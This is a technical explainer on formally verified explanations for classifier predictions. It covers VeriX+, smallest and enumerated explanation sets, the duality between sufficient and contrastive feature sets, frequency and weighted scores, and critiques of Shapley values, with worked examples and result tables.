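Testing features one by one wastes queries if most of them can be freed. VeriX+ splits the features, in their chosen order, into two halves and tries to free the whole first half at once. If the solver finds no counterexample, VeriX+ frees that half with a single query. Otherwise, it keeps splitting that half, down to single features if necessary, before moving on to the second half.

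Suppose only the sixth of 16 features has to stay fixed. Binary search first tries to free features 1–8 together and fails. It then frees 1–4 as a group, fails with 5–8 and 5–6, frees 5, and fails with 6. Finally, it frees 7 and 8 separately, and 9–12 and 13–16 as groups. This takes 10 queries instead of the 16 needed to test features one by one. Both methods end with the same set, because binary search frees only groups that the one-by-one method, going in the same order, would also free.

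How many queries this avoids depends on the size of the explanation set. If every feature can be freed, two queries are enough. If none can, the failed group queries are added to the individual ones, and by Wu and colleagues' formula a 784-pixel image would need 1,295 queries instead of the usual 784.

VeriX+ also speeds up each query. With ten classes, a query consists of up to nine checks, one for each class that might score higher than the original prediction. VeriX+ checks the most likely of these classes first, so a query that fails usually fails early.

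The table compares VeriX with VeriX+ using the new order, the sorted checks and binary search. The averages cover the first 100 test images, excluding those for which the empty set is sufficient. CIFAR10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. Pixels could change by up to 5% on MNIST and up to 1% on the other two datasets.

| Network | Pixels in image | VeriX: set size | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: set size | VeriX+: seconds |
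|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 784 | 186.7 | 92.3 | 179.5 | 28.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 784 | 105.7 | 439.2 | 100.8 | 42.0 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 1,024 | 529.4 | 614.9 | 333.6 | 149.7 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1,024 | 569.0 | 1,897.6 | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | 1,024 | 588.9 | 438.0 | 465.8 | 238.8 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | 1,024 | 664.8 | 1,617.0 | 553.5 | 371.1 |

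VeriX+ is faster on every network, by a factor of about two to ten. But all six networks are tiny, with just 20 ReLUs each, according to the layer listings in an earlier version of the paper, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Wu, Li and colleagues (2024). The convolutional layers have no ReLUs, so they add only linear equations. Accuracy ranges from 86% to 96% on the MNIST and GTSRB networks. The sets are still large, and those for the convolutional CIFAR10 network contain more than half of the pixels.

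Wu and colleagues also tested two transformers, the type of network behind language models. One of them classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and its features are tokens, which are words or parts of words. For reviews of more than 500 tokens, VeriX+ found sets of 15 tokens on average in 37 seconds. Wu and colleagues left out reviews whose sets had 50 tokens or more, so the average covers only short explanations. In one example sentence, fixing "intelligent" and "movies" guaranteed a positive classification under any permitted change to the other words.

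VeriX+ offers a version of QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm, as an alternative to binary search. If it can't free the first half of the features, it tries the second half before splitting the first, which changes the order in which it tests features. With VeriX's order, this shortened the sets for the fully connected GTSRB network from 529 to 485 pixels, but with the new order it barely shortened them and took longer.

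Wu and colleagues report that QuickXplain averaged 437 queries on the fully connected MNIST network, compared with 784 for one-by-one deletion. On the convolutional CIFAR10 network it averaged 985, hardly fewer than the 1,024 pixels, because almost half of them ended up in the set. An earlier method by Izza and colleagues, also based on binary search, starts again from the first feature whenever it finds one that must stay fixed. It needed 1,203 queries on the same MNIST network, more than the 784 needed to test each pixel once.

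### Finding a smallest set

The deletion algorithm may return {2,3} when {1} would have been enough. Trying every deletion order would find a smallest set, but even 20 features have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders.

Ignatiev and colleagues use counterexamples to narrow the search. A counterexample changes some of the input's features and thereby its predicted class. Every sufficient set must contain at least one of the changed features, because a set with none of them would still allow the counterexample. A set that contains at least one changed feature from every counterexample is called a *hitting set*.

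The method repeatedly picks a smallest hitting set for the groups found so far and asks the solver whether it is sufficient. If it is, the search is over. If not, the counterexample supplies a new group. For the input (0,0,0,1), a run could go as follows:

| Candidate | Counterexample | New group |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | (1,1,1,1) | {1,2,3} |
| {2} | (1,0,1,1) | {1,3} |
| {3} | (1,1,0,1) | {1,2} |
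| {1} | none | – |

After the third query, feature 1 is the only feature that belongs to all three groups. The fourth query proves that {1} is sufficient. No sufficient set can be smaller, because every sufficient set is a hitting set and the method always tests a smallest hitting set.

The four queries here are no more than deletion needs for four features. But the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features, and each round requires finding a smallest hitting set, which is itself a hard problem. In the 2019 experiments, the method finished within the time limit on nine of the 12 tabular datasets. On those nine, a smallest set contained 53% of the features on average, compared with 58% for the sets found by deletion. On a hepatitis dataset, the method shortened the explanation by about two features out of 11 but raised the average time from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds. On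 MNIST, it found no smallest set within an hour.

Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage of smallest sets was questionable, and in 2026 Wu and colleagues still describe them as often requiring too much computation to be practical. The frequency score doesn't require smallest sets, but listing all the minimal explanation sets also uses hitting sets.

### When the solver doesn't know

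The proof of minimality assumes that every feature in the set has a counterexample. In practice, solvers have time limits, such as 300 seconds per query in *VeriX*. If the solver times out, or a bound-based verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm keeps the feature fixed, because freeing it might break the guarantee. The final set is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

*VeriX* measured the effect by replacing its complete verifier with DeepPoly. On MNIST, the average set grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. Almost half of the pixels in the larger sets were therefore included because the bounds were loose rather than because the network's prediction depended on them. On GTSRB, the sets grew only from 357 to 385 pixels, with no gain in time. *VeriX* attributes the smaller increase to the smaller ε, since bounds are tighter over a smaller region.

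If the solver times out on some features, only those features may be superfluous, so it is enough to test them again with more time. A feature with a counterexample belongs to every minimal explanation set contained in the result, by the same argument as in the proof. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* gives an example with nine features from a breast cancer dataset. The solver frees features 1 to 5 and 8, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and times out on features 7 and 9. The result is {6,7,9}, in which only feature 6 is certain to be necessary.

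The paper proposes reporting undecided features separately. Its algorithm also lets them vary in later queries, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. In the example, it now also finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, and reports 6, 8 and 9 as confirmed and 7 as unknown. This is more informative than a single list, but {6,7,8,9} isn't a minimal explanation set, because the first run had already proved {6,7,9} sufficient. The counterexample for feature 8 works only if feature 7 changes too.

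This matters more for a frequency score than for a single explanation. A set with a few superfluous pixels still guarantees the prediction. But if such sets are counted, a feature can score above 0 without belonging to any minimal explanation set, so a positive score no longer proves that the feature is relevant. Anyone who counts sets from a solver with a time limit should therefore report how many features in them have no counterexample.

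## How are all the sets for one input enumerated, and what if the search stops early?

The frequency score divides by the number of minimal explanation sets, so an exact score requires all of them. Running the deletion algorithm in every possible feature order would find them all, because the algorithm returns a given set when it tries to delete the features outside that set before any others, but there are far too many orders to try. Enumeration algorithms instead use contrastive sets to steer the search towards explanation sets they haven't found yet.

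### The duality

A hitting set contains at least one feature from each of a group of sets, and it is minimal if dropping any feature makes it miss one of them. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the minimal explanation sets for an input are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive sets, and vice versa. The proof builds on Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

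In the one-unit network with features of 0 or 1, the input (1,1,1,1) has the contrastive sets {1} and {2,3}. A set that hits both must contain 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal ones are {1,2} and {1,3}. Conversely, a set that hits both {1,2} and {1,3} must contain either 1 or both 2 and 3, so the minimal ones are {1} and {2,3}. The same relation holds for Alice's rejected loan application and the worked example in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). In both, {2,3} is the only minimal set that hits {2} and {3}.

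A set S is sufficient if changing the features outside it cannot change the prediction. This is the case exactly when S hits every contrastive set, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. The minimal sets of either type, from which no feature can be removed, are therefore the minimal sets that hit every set of the other type. The argument works for any permitted region, as long as both types use the same one. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that it does not work for contrastive sets that aim at one particular class, such as the sets of pixels that can turn a "3" into an "8" specifically.

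One verification query per feature finds every feature with a frequency score of 1, even without a full enumeration. The query checks whether changing that feature alone can change the prediction. If it can, the feature is a contrastive set by itself, so every minimal explanation set must contain it. Conversely, if every minimal explanation set contains a feature, that feature by itself intersects all of them, so it is a contrastive set.

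Lower scores require counting explanation sets. A solver can list contrastive sets by finding one, blocking it and looking for the next, but Ignatiev and colleagues knew of no comparable method for explanation sets. Létoffé and colleagues note that a complete list of contrastive sets is enough to tell which features are relevant. However, *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) proves that computing a frequency score from such a list is intractable in general, even if every contrastive set has only two features. Practical algorithms build the lists of explanation sets and contrastive sets at the same time.

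### The algorithm, line by line

The usual method adapts MARCO, an algorithm for finding minimal conflicts in systems of constraints that cannot all hold. Yu and colleagues use this version:

1. Start with two empty lists, one for minimal explanation sets and one for contrastive sets.
2. Pick a candidate Y that is a minimal hitting set of the explanation sets found so far and is not yet in the contrastive list. If there is none, stop.
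3. Ask the solver whether the prediction can change when only the features in Y are free.
4. If it can, add Y to the contrastive list.
5. If it can't, the features outside Y form a sufficient set. Shrink it with the deletion algorithm and add the result to the explanation list.
6. Go back to step 2.

For the input (1,1,1,1), with deletion in the order x1, x2, x3, x4, a run could go as follows:

| Candidate Y | Can freeing Y change the class? | What the algorithm records |
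|---|---|---|
| empty set | no | {1,2,3,4} shrinks to the explanation set {1,3} |
| {1} | yes, e.g. (0,1,1,1) | contrastive set {1} |
| {3} | no | {1,2,4} shrinks to the explanation set {1,2} |
| {2,3} | yes, e.g. (1,0,0,1) | contrastive set {2,3} |
| none left | – | stop |

The run takes four queries to test the candidates and seven more for the two deletions.

Step 4 needs no deletion because Y is already minimal. Any smaller set would contain no features from at least one known explanation set, so that set's features would all stay fixed and guarantee the prediction. Step 5 always finds a new explanation set because the one it returns has no features in Y, while every known one has at least one.

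The algorithm also cannot stop before it has found every explanation set. Suppose it stopped without finding an explanation set X. X contains none of the listed sets, so the features outside X include at least one feature from each listed set, and therefore include a minimal hitting set of the list. When the algorithm stops, every minimal hitting set of the list is contrastive. Freeing the features outside X could then change the prediction, so X would not be sufficient.

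A logic solver carries out step 2 without using the network. It keeps one yes-or-no variable per feature and a growing list of conditions, as *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) describes for a similar algorithm. The explanation set {1,3} adds the condition "Y contains 1 or 3", and the contrastive set {1} adds "Y does not contain 1". After the second row of the table, only candidates with feature 3 satisfy both.

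Ignatiev and colleagues tested a version of this method on boosted trees, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, and listed every set for every input in six tabular datasets. The figures are averages per input, and a query here is one call to the solver.

| Dataset | Explanation sets | Contrastive sets | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Compas | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
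| Spambase (ten words per email) | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| German credit | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748.2 | 16.9 |

Enumerating all the sets was easily feasible for these models, although the slowest input in the German credit data took 193 seconds. Enumeration is harder for neural networks, mainly because each query takes longer.

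Changing what counts as a feature is one way to avoid the queries. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use a duality-based enumeration on three vision models, including ResNet18 and VGG19. Their features are concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", which they erase from the network's internal representation of an image. They assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the network's prediction from the original to a different one, so they can test a set by running the network once with all the other concepts erased. Their experiments support this assumption, but they do not prove it for these networks, so the sets lack the guarantee that a solver would give.

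### How many sets can there be?

Suppose a network returns class 1 if at least 10 of its 20 binary features are on, which a single unit can compute. For the input with every feature on, any 10 features guarantee the class and no nine do. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 features out of 20, so this prediction has that many minimal explanation sets. It also has 167,960 contrastive sets, because changing the class means switching off 11 features. Enumerating all the minimal explanation sets gives every feature the same score, 0.5, because each feature appears in half of them.

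A model with 20 features can have at most 184,756 minimal explanation sets for one input. No minimal set contains another, and Sperner's theorem limits such a family to the number of ways to choose half of the features. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the limit is about 3 × 10^234.

The search can be long even when there are few explanation sets, because the algorithm has to complete both lists before it stops. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) shows that one list can be exponentially longer than the other. The paper studies finite automata, which read a string symbol by symbol and accept or reject it, but the argument applies to any classifier.

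Suppose 20 features are divided into ten pairs, and the class is 1 if both features of at least one pair are on. With every feature on, the minimal explanation sets are the ten pairs. A contrastive set has to switch off one feature in each pair, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 of them. The algorithm might find all ten explanation sets early, which would make the scores exact, but it would still have to go through the 1,024 contrastive sets to confirm that no explanation set was missing.

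### Stopping before the end

The algorithm proves that each explanation set is minimal before adding it to the list, so the sets found are correct even if the search stops early. This makes it an *anytime* algorithm. After an early stop, the share of the found sets that contain a feature estimates that feature's frequency score.

In the run above, stopping after the first row leaves only {1,3}. The estimates are then 1 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for x3, while the exact scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A positive estimate proves that a feature is relevant, but an estimate of 0 doesn't prove that it is irrelevant, and an estimate of 1 doesn't prove that every set contains it. For x1, the proof comes in the next row, with the contrastive set {1}.

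The algorithm looks for contrastive sets, even though the score counts explanation sets. It would work equally well the other way round, with candidates that hit the known contrastive sets and a query that tests whether each candidate is sufficient. Yu and colleagues chose to target contrastive sets because the search starts with small candidates, when there are few known sets to hit. Freeing a few features often leaves the prediction unchanged, and each time the algorithm gains an explanation set. If it targeted explanation sets, the same small candidates would usually be insufficient, and it would collect many contrastive sets first.

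Targeting contrastive sets also makes the early explanation sets more varied. If every explanation set found so far contains a certain feature, that feature alone can be tested as a candidate contrastive set. The test shows whether any explanation set omits the feature and, if so, returns one.

### How fast do the estimates converge?

Yu and colleagues measured this on images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, for which they could compute the exact scores. The models were boosted trees, not neural networks, with 25 trees of depth 3 per class. The three tasks were telling the digit 1 from 3, telling 1 from 7, and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of pixels and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

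| Seconds of search | 1 against 3 | 1 against 7 | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 120 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 600 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 1,200 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.49 means that about three quarters of the pixel pairs are in the right order, and 0.80 means that about nine tenths are. For 1 against 3, reaching 0.80 took 20 minutes per image. The scores' total absolute error over the 100 pixels also fell, from 5.74 after 10 seconds to 2.67 after 20 minutes.

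Yu and colleagues had no exact scores for full-size images of 28 × 28 pixels, so they compared shorter searches with a two-hour search. After one hour, tau was between 0.87 and 0.92. This is weaker evidence than the figures for small images, because it shows that the ranking had nearly stopped changing but not that it was correct. If the search tends to find certain explanation sets late, both the one-hour and two-hour searches could miss them. Yu and colleagues say that whether the estimates converge quickly in general "remains an open question".

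### Switching targets during the search

Targeting contrastive sets gives good early estimates but takes longer to finish. In their later method, Yu and colleagues start with contrastive sets and switch to explanation sets partway through, keeping everything found so far. The algorithm looks at the last 50 sets of each type and switches if either of two conditions holds:

- The explanation sets are on average at least twice as large as the contrastive sets.
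- The size of the newest contrastive set is within one feature of the recent average.

The first condition matters for running time because when contrastive sets are small, most of the queries needed to extract them end with a counterexample, which is usually faster to find than a proof that none exists. The second condition is a sign that the explanation sets found so far are varied enough for the size of the candidates to have stabilized.

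The tests covered 75 inputs from the three small-image tasks and two text datasets, again with boosted trees.

| Target | Average seconds until the scores are exact |
|---|---|
| Contrastive sets throughout | 19,312 |
| Explanation sets throughout | 3,255 |
| Contrastive sets, then explanation sets | 3,510 |

Switching takes slightly longer to finish than targeting explanation sets throughout, but it gives better early estimates. The advantage of starting with contrastive sets is brief. Targeting explanation sets gave the better ranking after about 1% of the slowest method's total time for each input, and the smaller error after about 4%.

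The search that targeted explanation sets found more of them than the search that targeted contrastive sets, even early on, when its scores were worse. This doesn't fit the earlier claim that targeting explanation sets would produce them slowly. Yu and colleagues attribute the worse scores to a lack of variety among the sets. The number of sets found is therefore a poor measure of how accurate the scores are.

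The best target also depends on the model. For finite automata, *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* reports that targeting explanation sets was faster on average, but targeting contrastive sets worked better on the hardest cases. Testing each feature alone first, to find all the contrastive sets of size one, helped on several of the paper's benchmarks but not on mazes. There seem to be no comparable convergence results for neural networks, so it is hard to estimate from the times above how long a search on a network would take.

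### A partial list is not a fair sample

Some explanation sets are much easier for an algorithm to reach than others. If the search stops early, the sets it has found are therefore not a random sample like a Pollster's, in which each person was equally likely to be included, and the share that contain a feature is not a reliable estimate of its share among all sets.

The input (0,0,0,0) in the one-unit network has two minimal explanation sets, {1} and {2,3}, so x1 has a frequency score of 0.5. Suppose we estimate this score by running the deletion algorithm many times, each time in a random order. As with (0,0,0,1), the algorithm returns {2,3} if it tries to delete x1 before both x2 and x3, and {1} otherwise. x1 comes first among these three features in a third of the orders, so the algorithm returns {1} two thirds of the time. As the number of runs grows, the estimate for x1 therefore approaches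 0.67 rather than 0.5.

The error grows as the sets differ more in size. If the rule were "x1 and at least one of nine other features", the input with every feature at 0 would have two explanation sets, {1} and the set of all nine others. x1 would still score 0.5, but random deletion would return {1} nine times out of ten.

Counting each distinct set once corrects the bias toward sets that are easy for the search to reach, but only when the list is complete. If the search stops early, those sets are still more likely to be on the list.

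A maze example in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* shows the same effect with more sets. An automaton rejects a path of 13 moves, with eight minimal explanation sets: {13}, {8,9}, {8,10}, {10,11}, {9,11}, {7,11}, {11,12} and {8,11}. Move 11 is in five of them and scores 0.625, while move 13 is in one and scores 0.125. Random deletion keeps move 13 if, when it tries to delete that move, the moves it has yet to try contain none of the other seven sets. This happens in about 41% of orders, so the estimate for move 13 would be more than three times its exact score. A method that returns a smallest explanation set would always return {13} and never include move 11.

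A partial list is easier to interpret if the search goes through the sets in order of size. Ignatiev and colleagues studied boosted trees that distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, and listed the first 2,000 contrastive sets for an image, smallest first. For a real "6", many pixels, including some at the edge of the image, could each change the prediction on their own. The program that generated the fake digits sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier had learned to use this flaw. By the duality, every pixel that can change the prediction on its own belongs to every minimal explanation set for the image, so these pixels can be identified without listing the explanation sets.

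### What does one set per input count?

Finding one explanation set for each of many inputs takes much less computation than enumerating every set for each input. However, counting how often each feature appears in these single sets can mislead, because the set found for an input can depend on the order in which features are deleted. Repeating the computation with the same order doesn't reveal this, because it returns the same set every time.

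The table shows the effect over all 16 inputs of the one-unit network. The first row averages the exact frequency scores, and the other rows give the share of inputs whose single returned set contains the feature. The row for the random order gives the expected share.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sets for each input | 0.813 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| One set, order x1, x2, x3, x4 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0 |
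| One set, order x4, x3, x2, x1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0 |
| One set, new random order for each input | 0.833 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0 |

x2 and x3 have the same weight and play the same role in the rule, yet x3 ranks above x2 with one fixed order and below it with the other. More data would not help, since the table already covers every possible input. A random order restores the tie but still overstates x1 slightly.

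A study that computes one set per input therefore counts how often its search procedure kept a feature, given a particular feature order and solver time limit. If the sets are truly minimal, a counted feature is relevant for the inputs where it was kept. But the count is not an average of frequency scores unless every input has only one minimal explanation set. Repeating the count with a different feature order gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on the search.

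A study that has enough compute for only one deletion run per input could instead test each feature alone, using the same number of queries. The share of inputs for which a feature can change the prediction by itself equals the share for which its frequency score is exactly 1, and it does not depend on the order in which features are tested. In the one-unit network, this share is 0.75 for x1 and 0.25 for both x2 and x3.

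## How do the counts for one input compare with other importance scores?

The frequency score counts every minimal explanation set equally, whatever its size. Some other scores weight the sets differently, and the best-known alternative, the Shapley value, doesn't use them. These scores can rank the features of a single input in different orders.

### Three scores from the same sets

The *weighted frequency score* gives each set one point and divides it equally among the set's members. Yu and colleagues define it for a feature i as

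weighted score(i) = (sum of 1/|S| over the minimal explanation sets S that contain i) / (number of minimal explanation sets)

where |S| is the number of features in S. Each set contributes exactly one point, so the weighted scores for an input add up to 1.

Biradar and colleagues adapt the *responsibility index* from research on causation. A feature's index is 1/|S|, where S is the smallest minimal explanation set that contains the feature, or 0 if no set contains it. The index does not depend on how many sets there are.

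The table compares the three scores on two inputs of the one-unit network with features of 0 or 1.

| Input | Minimal explanation sets | Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | {1,2}, {1,3} | Frequency | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| | | Weighted frequency | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| | | Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0,0,0,1) | {1}, {2,3} | Frequency | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
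| | | Weighted frequency | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| | | Responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

For (1,1,1,1), the responsibility index gives x1 the same score as x2 and x3, although x1 is in every set. For (0,0,0,1), the frequency score also ties all three, although x1 guarantees the prediction by itself and x2 and x3 do so only together. The weighted score ranks x1 first for both inputs. However, it gives x1 the same value each time, so it doesn't show that x1 is in every set only for the first input.

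In the earlier loan example with three sets, the weighted score is 1/3 each for the credit score and the bank balance, and 1/6 each for age and purpose. This resolves the earlier objection that all four features scored equally. The responsibility index can even reverse a ranking. In the maze example from *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, move 11 belongs to five of the eight sets, and those five are all pairs, while move 13 forms a set by itself. Move 11 ranks higher on both frequency scores, but move 13 ranks higher on responsibility, by 1 to 1/2.

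The weighting may make little difference in practice. Yu and colleagues found the basic and weighted scores almost identical after rescaling. We would expect this if most sets for an input are about the same size, because if every set has k features, the weighted score is the basic score divided by k.

### Features as voters

Both frequency scores correspond to power indices from voting theory. In the simplest voting game, each coalition either wins or loses, and extra members never turn a win into a loss. A minimal winning coalition is one that would lose if any single member left. If features are the voters, a sufficient set is a winning coalition and a minimal explanation set is a minimal winning coalition.

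The prediction for (1,1,1,1) corresponds to a vote in a council whose four members have 2, 1, 1 and 0 votes, where a motion needs 3 votes to pass. A motion passes only if the first member and at least one of the second and third support it. The fourth member never affects the result.

The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal winning coalitions that contain a voter, and the Deegan-Packel index divides one point equally among the members of each of these coalitions. Biradar and colleagues use both as plain totals, so for (1,1,1,1) the Holler-Packel values are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the Deegan-Packel values are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Dividing these totals by the number of sets gives the basic and weighted frequency scores, and affects which axioms the scores satisfy.

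### Which axioms lead to which score?

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their three indices is the only score that satisfies a certain list of axioms. All three lists include symmetry, meaning that renumbering the features doesn't change their scores, and the null feature axiom, which gives 0 to any feature that is in no minimal explanation set.

The lists for the two power indices also include *minimal monotonicity*, which compares a feature's scores across inputs or models. If every set that contains the feature in one case also occurs in a second case, its score in the second case must be at least as high. The two scores must therefore be equal if the same sets contain the feature in both cases.

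A final axiom, efficiency, fixes what the scores add up to. For the Holler-Packel index, the total must equal the number of sets containing each feature, summed over all features. A reader could reasonably reject this axiom as circular, since nobody would ask for that total without already wanting to count sets. The Deegan-Packel total is the number of sets, which is more natural but assumes that a set of ten features should add no more to the total than a set of one.

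Minimal monotonicity is also open to doubt. For the input (1,1), a model that returns x1 has the single set {1}, and a model that returns 1 if x1 or x2 is 1 has the sets {1} and {2}. In both models, the only set that contains x1 is {1}, so under the axiom x1 must have the same score in both. Its frequency score falls from 1 in the first model to 1/2 in the second, which seems reasonable because x2 alone is enough to determine the second model's output.

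The same example shows why the scores cannot always add up to 1 under these axioms. If they did, x1 would score 1 in the model that returns x1, and x2 would score 1 in a model that returns x2. By minimal monotonicity, both would then score 1 in the "x1 or x2" model, for a total of 2. Biradar and colleagues state this impossibility as a general result. The weighted frequency score does add up to 1, so it must violate one of the axioms, in this case minimal monotonicity. The uniqueness proofs therefore support the plain totals but not the shares that Yu and colleagues use.

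The axioms for the responsibility index require a feature to score higher if the smallest set containing it is smaller, and to score 1 if the only set containing it has no other features. They also require that a feature made by merging others score no more than the sum of their scores. For (0,0,0,1), x2 and x3 each score 1/2, and merging them gives a feature that is sufficient alone and scores 1, the sum of their scores. The first requirement is the easiest to reject, because it ignores how many sets contain a feature.

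### Necessary and irrelevant features

A frequency score of 1 or 0 has a clear meaning that doesn't depend on these axioms. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature *necessary* if every minimal explanation set contains it (a score of 1) and *irrelevant* if none does (a score of 0).

A feature can have the highest score without being necessary. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier returns class 1 if at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and ignores x4. For the input (1,1,1,1), the minimal sets are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, so x1, x2 and x3 each score 2/3, and none of them is necessary.

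All three scores are 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant, but only the basic frequency score identifies necessary features. The weighted score reaches 1 only if the only set consists of that feature alone. A responsibility index of 1 means that the feature alone is sufficient. For (0,0,0,1), x1 has a responsibility index of 1 but isn't necessary, because {2,3} also guarantees the class.

Proving that a feature is irrelevant is harder than proving that it is necessary, which takes one query, as described earlier. To prove that a feature is relevant, we need only one sufficient set that stops being sufficient without it. To prove that it is irrelevant, we have to rule out every such set. Huang and colleagues show that even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class, necessity is quick to decide but relevance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm decides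 relevance quickly in every case.

### The Shapley value

SHAP approximates the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The features are again the players, but a set is worth the model's average output when the features in the set keep their given values and the others vary at random. This function, v(S), is the *characteristic function* of the game. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

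Shapley(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first factor is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the expected output when we learn the value of feature i, over all the orders in which we could learn the features.

For the input (1,1,1,1), suppose each free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The fourth feature never changes the average, so we only need to consider the eight subsets of the first three features.

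| Known features | Average class |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| {1} | 3/4 |
| {2} or {3} | 1/2 |
| {2,3} | 1/2 |
| {1,2}, {1,3} or {1,2,3} | 1 |

The first three features have six possible orders. In the two orders that start with x1, learning x1 raises the average from 3/8 to 3/4, a gain of 3/8. In the other four, it raises the average from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore (2 × 3/8 + 4 × 1/2) / 6 = 11/24. Learning x2 adds 1/8 in the two orders that start with x2, 1/4 in the order x1, x2, x3, and nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is (2 × 1/8 + 1/4) / 6 = 1/12. The value for x3 is the same, and the value for x4 is 0. The four values add up to 5/8, the difference between the prediction and the overall average.

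This is the same order as with the frequency score, but it depends on assuming equal probabilities. If 90% of loan applicants are employed and the other features are still evenly split, the Shapley value of x1 falls to about 0.09, while x2 and x3 rise to about 0.12. Employment then ranks below the other two, although nobody can get the loan without it. Being employed is so common that it explains little of how this applicant differs from the average. The frequency score stays the same because it doesn't depend on how common each value is.

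### Do Shapley values give credit to irrelevant features?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that Shapley values can mislead even when they are exact. In one example, a classifier with three binary features returns x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. For the input (1,0,1), the class is 0 and the only minimal explanation set is {1,2}, so feature x3 is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. This value comes from orders in which we learn x3 before x1, because while x1 could still be 0, learning that x3 is 1 makes class 1 more likely.

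A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of 0. For (1,1,1), the minimal explanation sets are {1,2} and {2,3}, so x1 is relevant and has a frequency score of 1/2. Its Shapley value is 0 because two effects cancel out. Learning x1 raises the average by 1/4 if we already know only x2, and lowers it by 1/4 if we already know only x3.

In the first of these cases, the irrelevant feature at least ranks last, since x1 and x2 have Shapley values of −1/4 and −3/8. Létoffé and colleagues repeat a more striking example that appears in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). It uses a regression tree, which returns a number instead of a class. The tree returns 1 if x1 is 1. Otherwise, it returns 3/2 if x2 is 1 and −1/2 if x2 is 0. For the input (1,1), x1 alone guarantees the output and x2 is irrelevant. But x1 has a Shapley value of 0 and x2 has 1/4, so the irrelevant feature gets all the credit.

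Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 possible functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of them, at least one input has an irrelevant feature with a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. This happens in about 10% of the roughly one million pairs of a function and an input. Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so the results for decision trees trained on six small datasets are more informative. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3.1% to 59.4% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. None of these models was a neural network. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of binary features from four upwards, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

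Separately, the SHAP tool only approximates Shapley values. On the same decision trees, its ranking matched the exact Shapley ranking for just 3.5% of 3,200 inputs.

### Objections and a corrected version

One objection was that the first counterexamples used only binary features and two classes. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) answer it in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* with examples that have more feature values and classes. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique to regression models.

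A deeper objection is that the two methods answer different questions, so a mismatch doesn't show that either is wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that irrelevant features should have no importance because they never appear in a minimal adversarial example, which is a minimal group of features whose change alters the class. It's true that they never appear in one, but this isn't independent evidence. If features can change by any amount, such a group is a contrastive set, and we already know that a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in at least one contrastive set.

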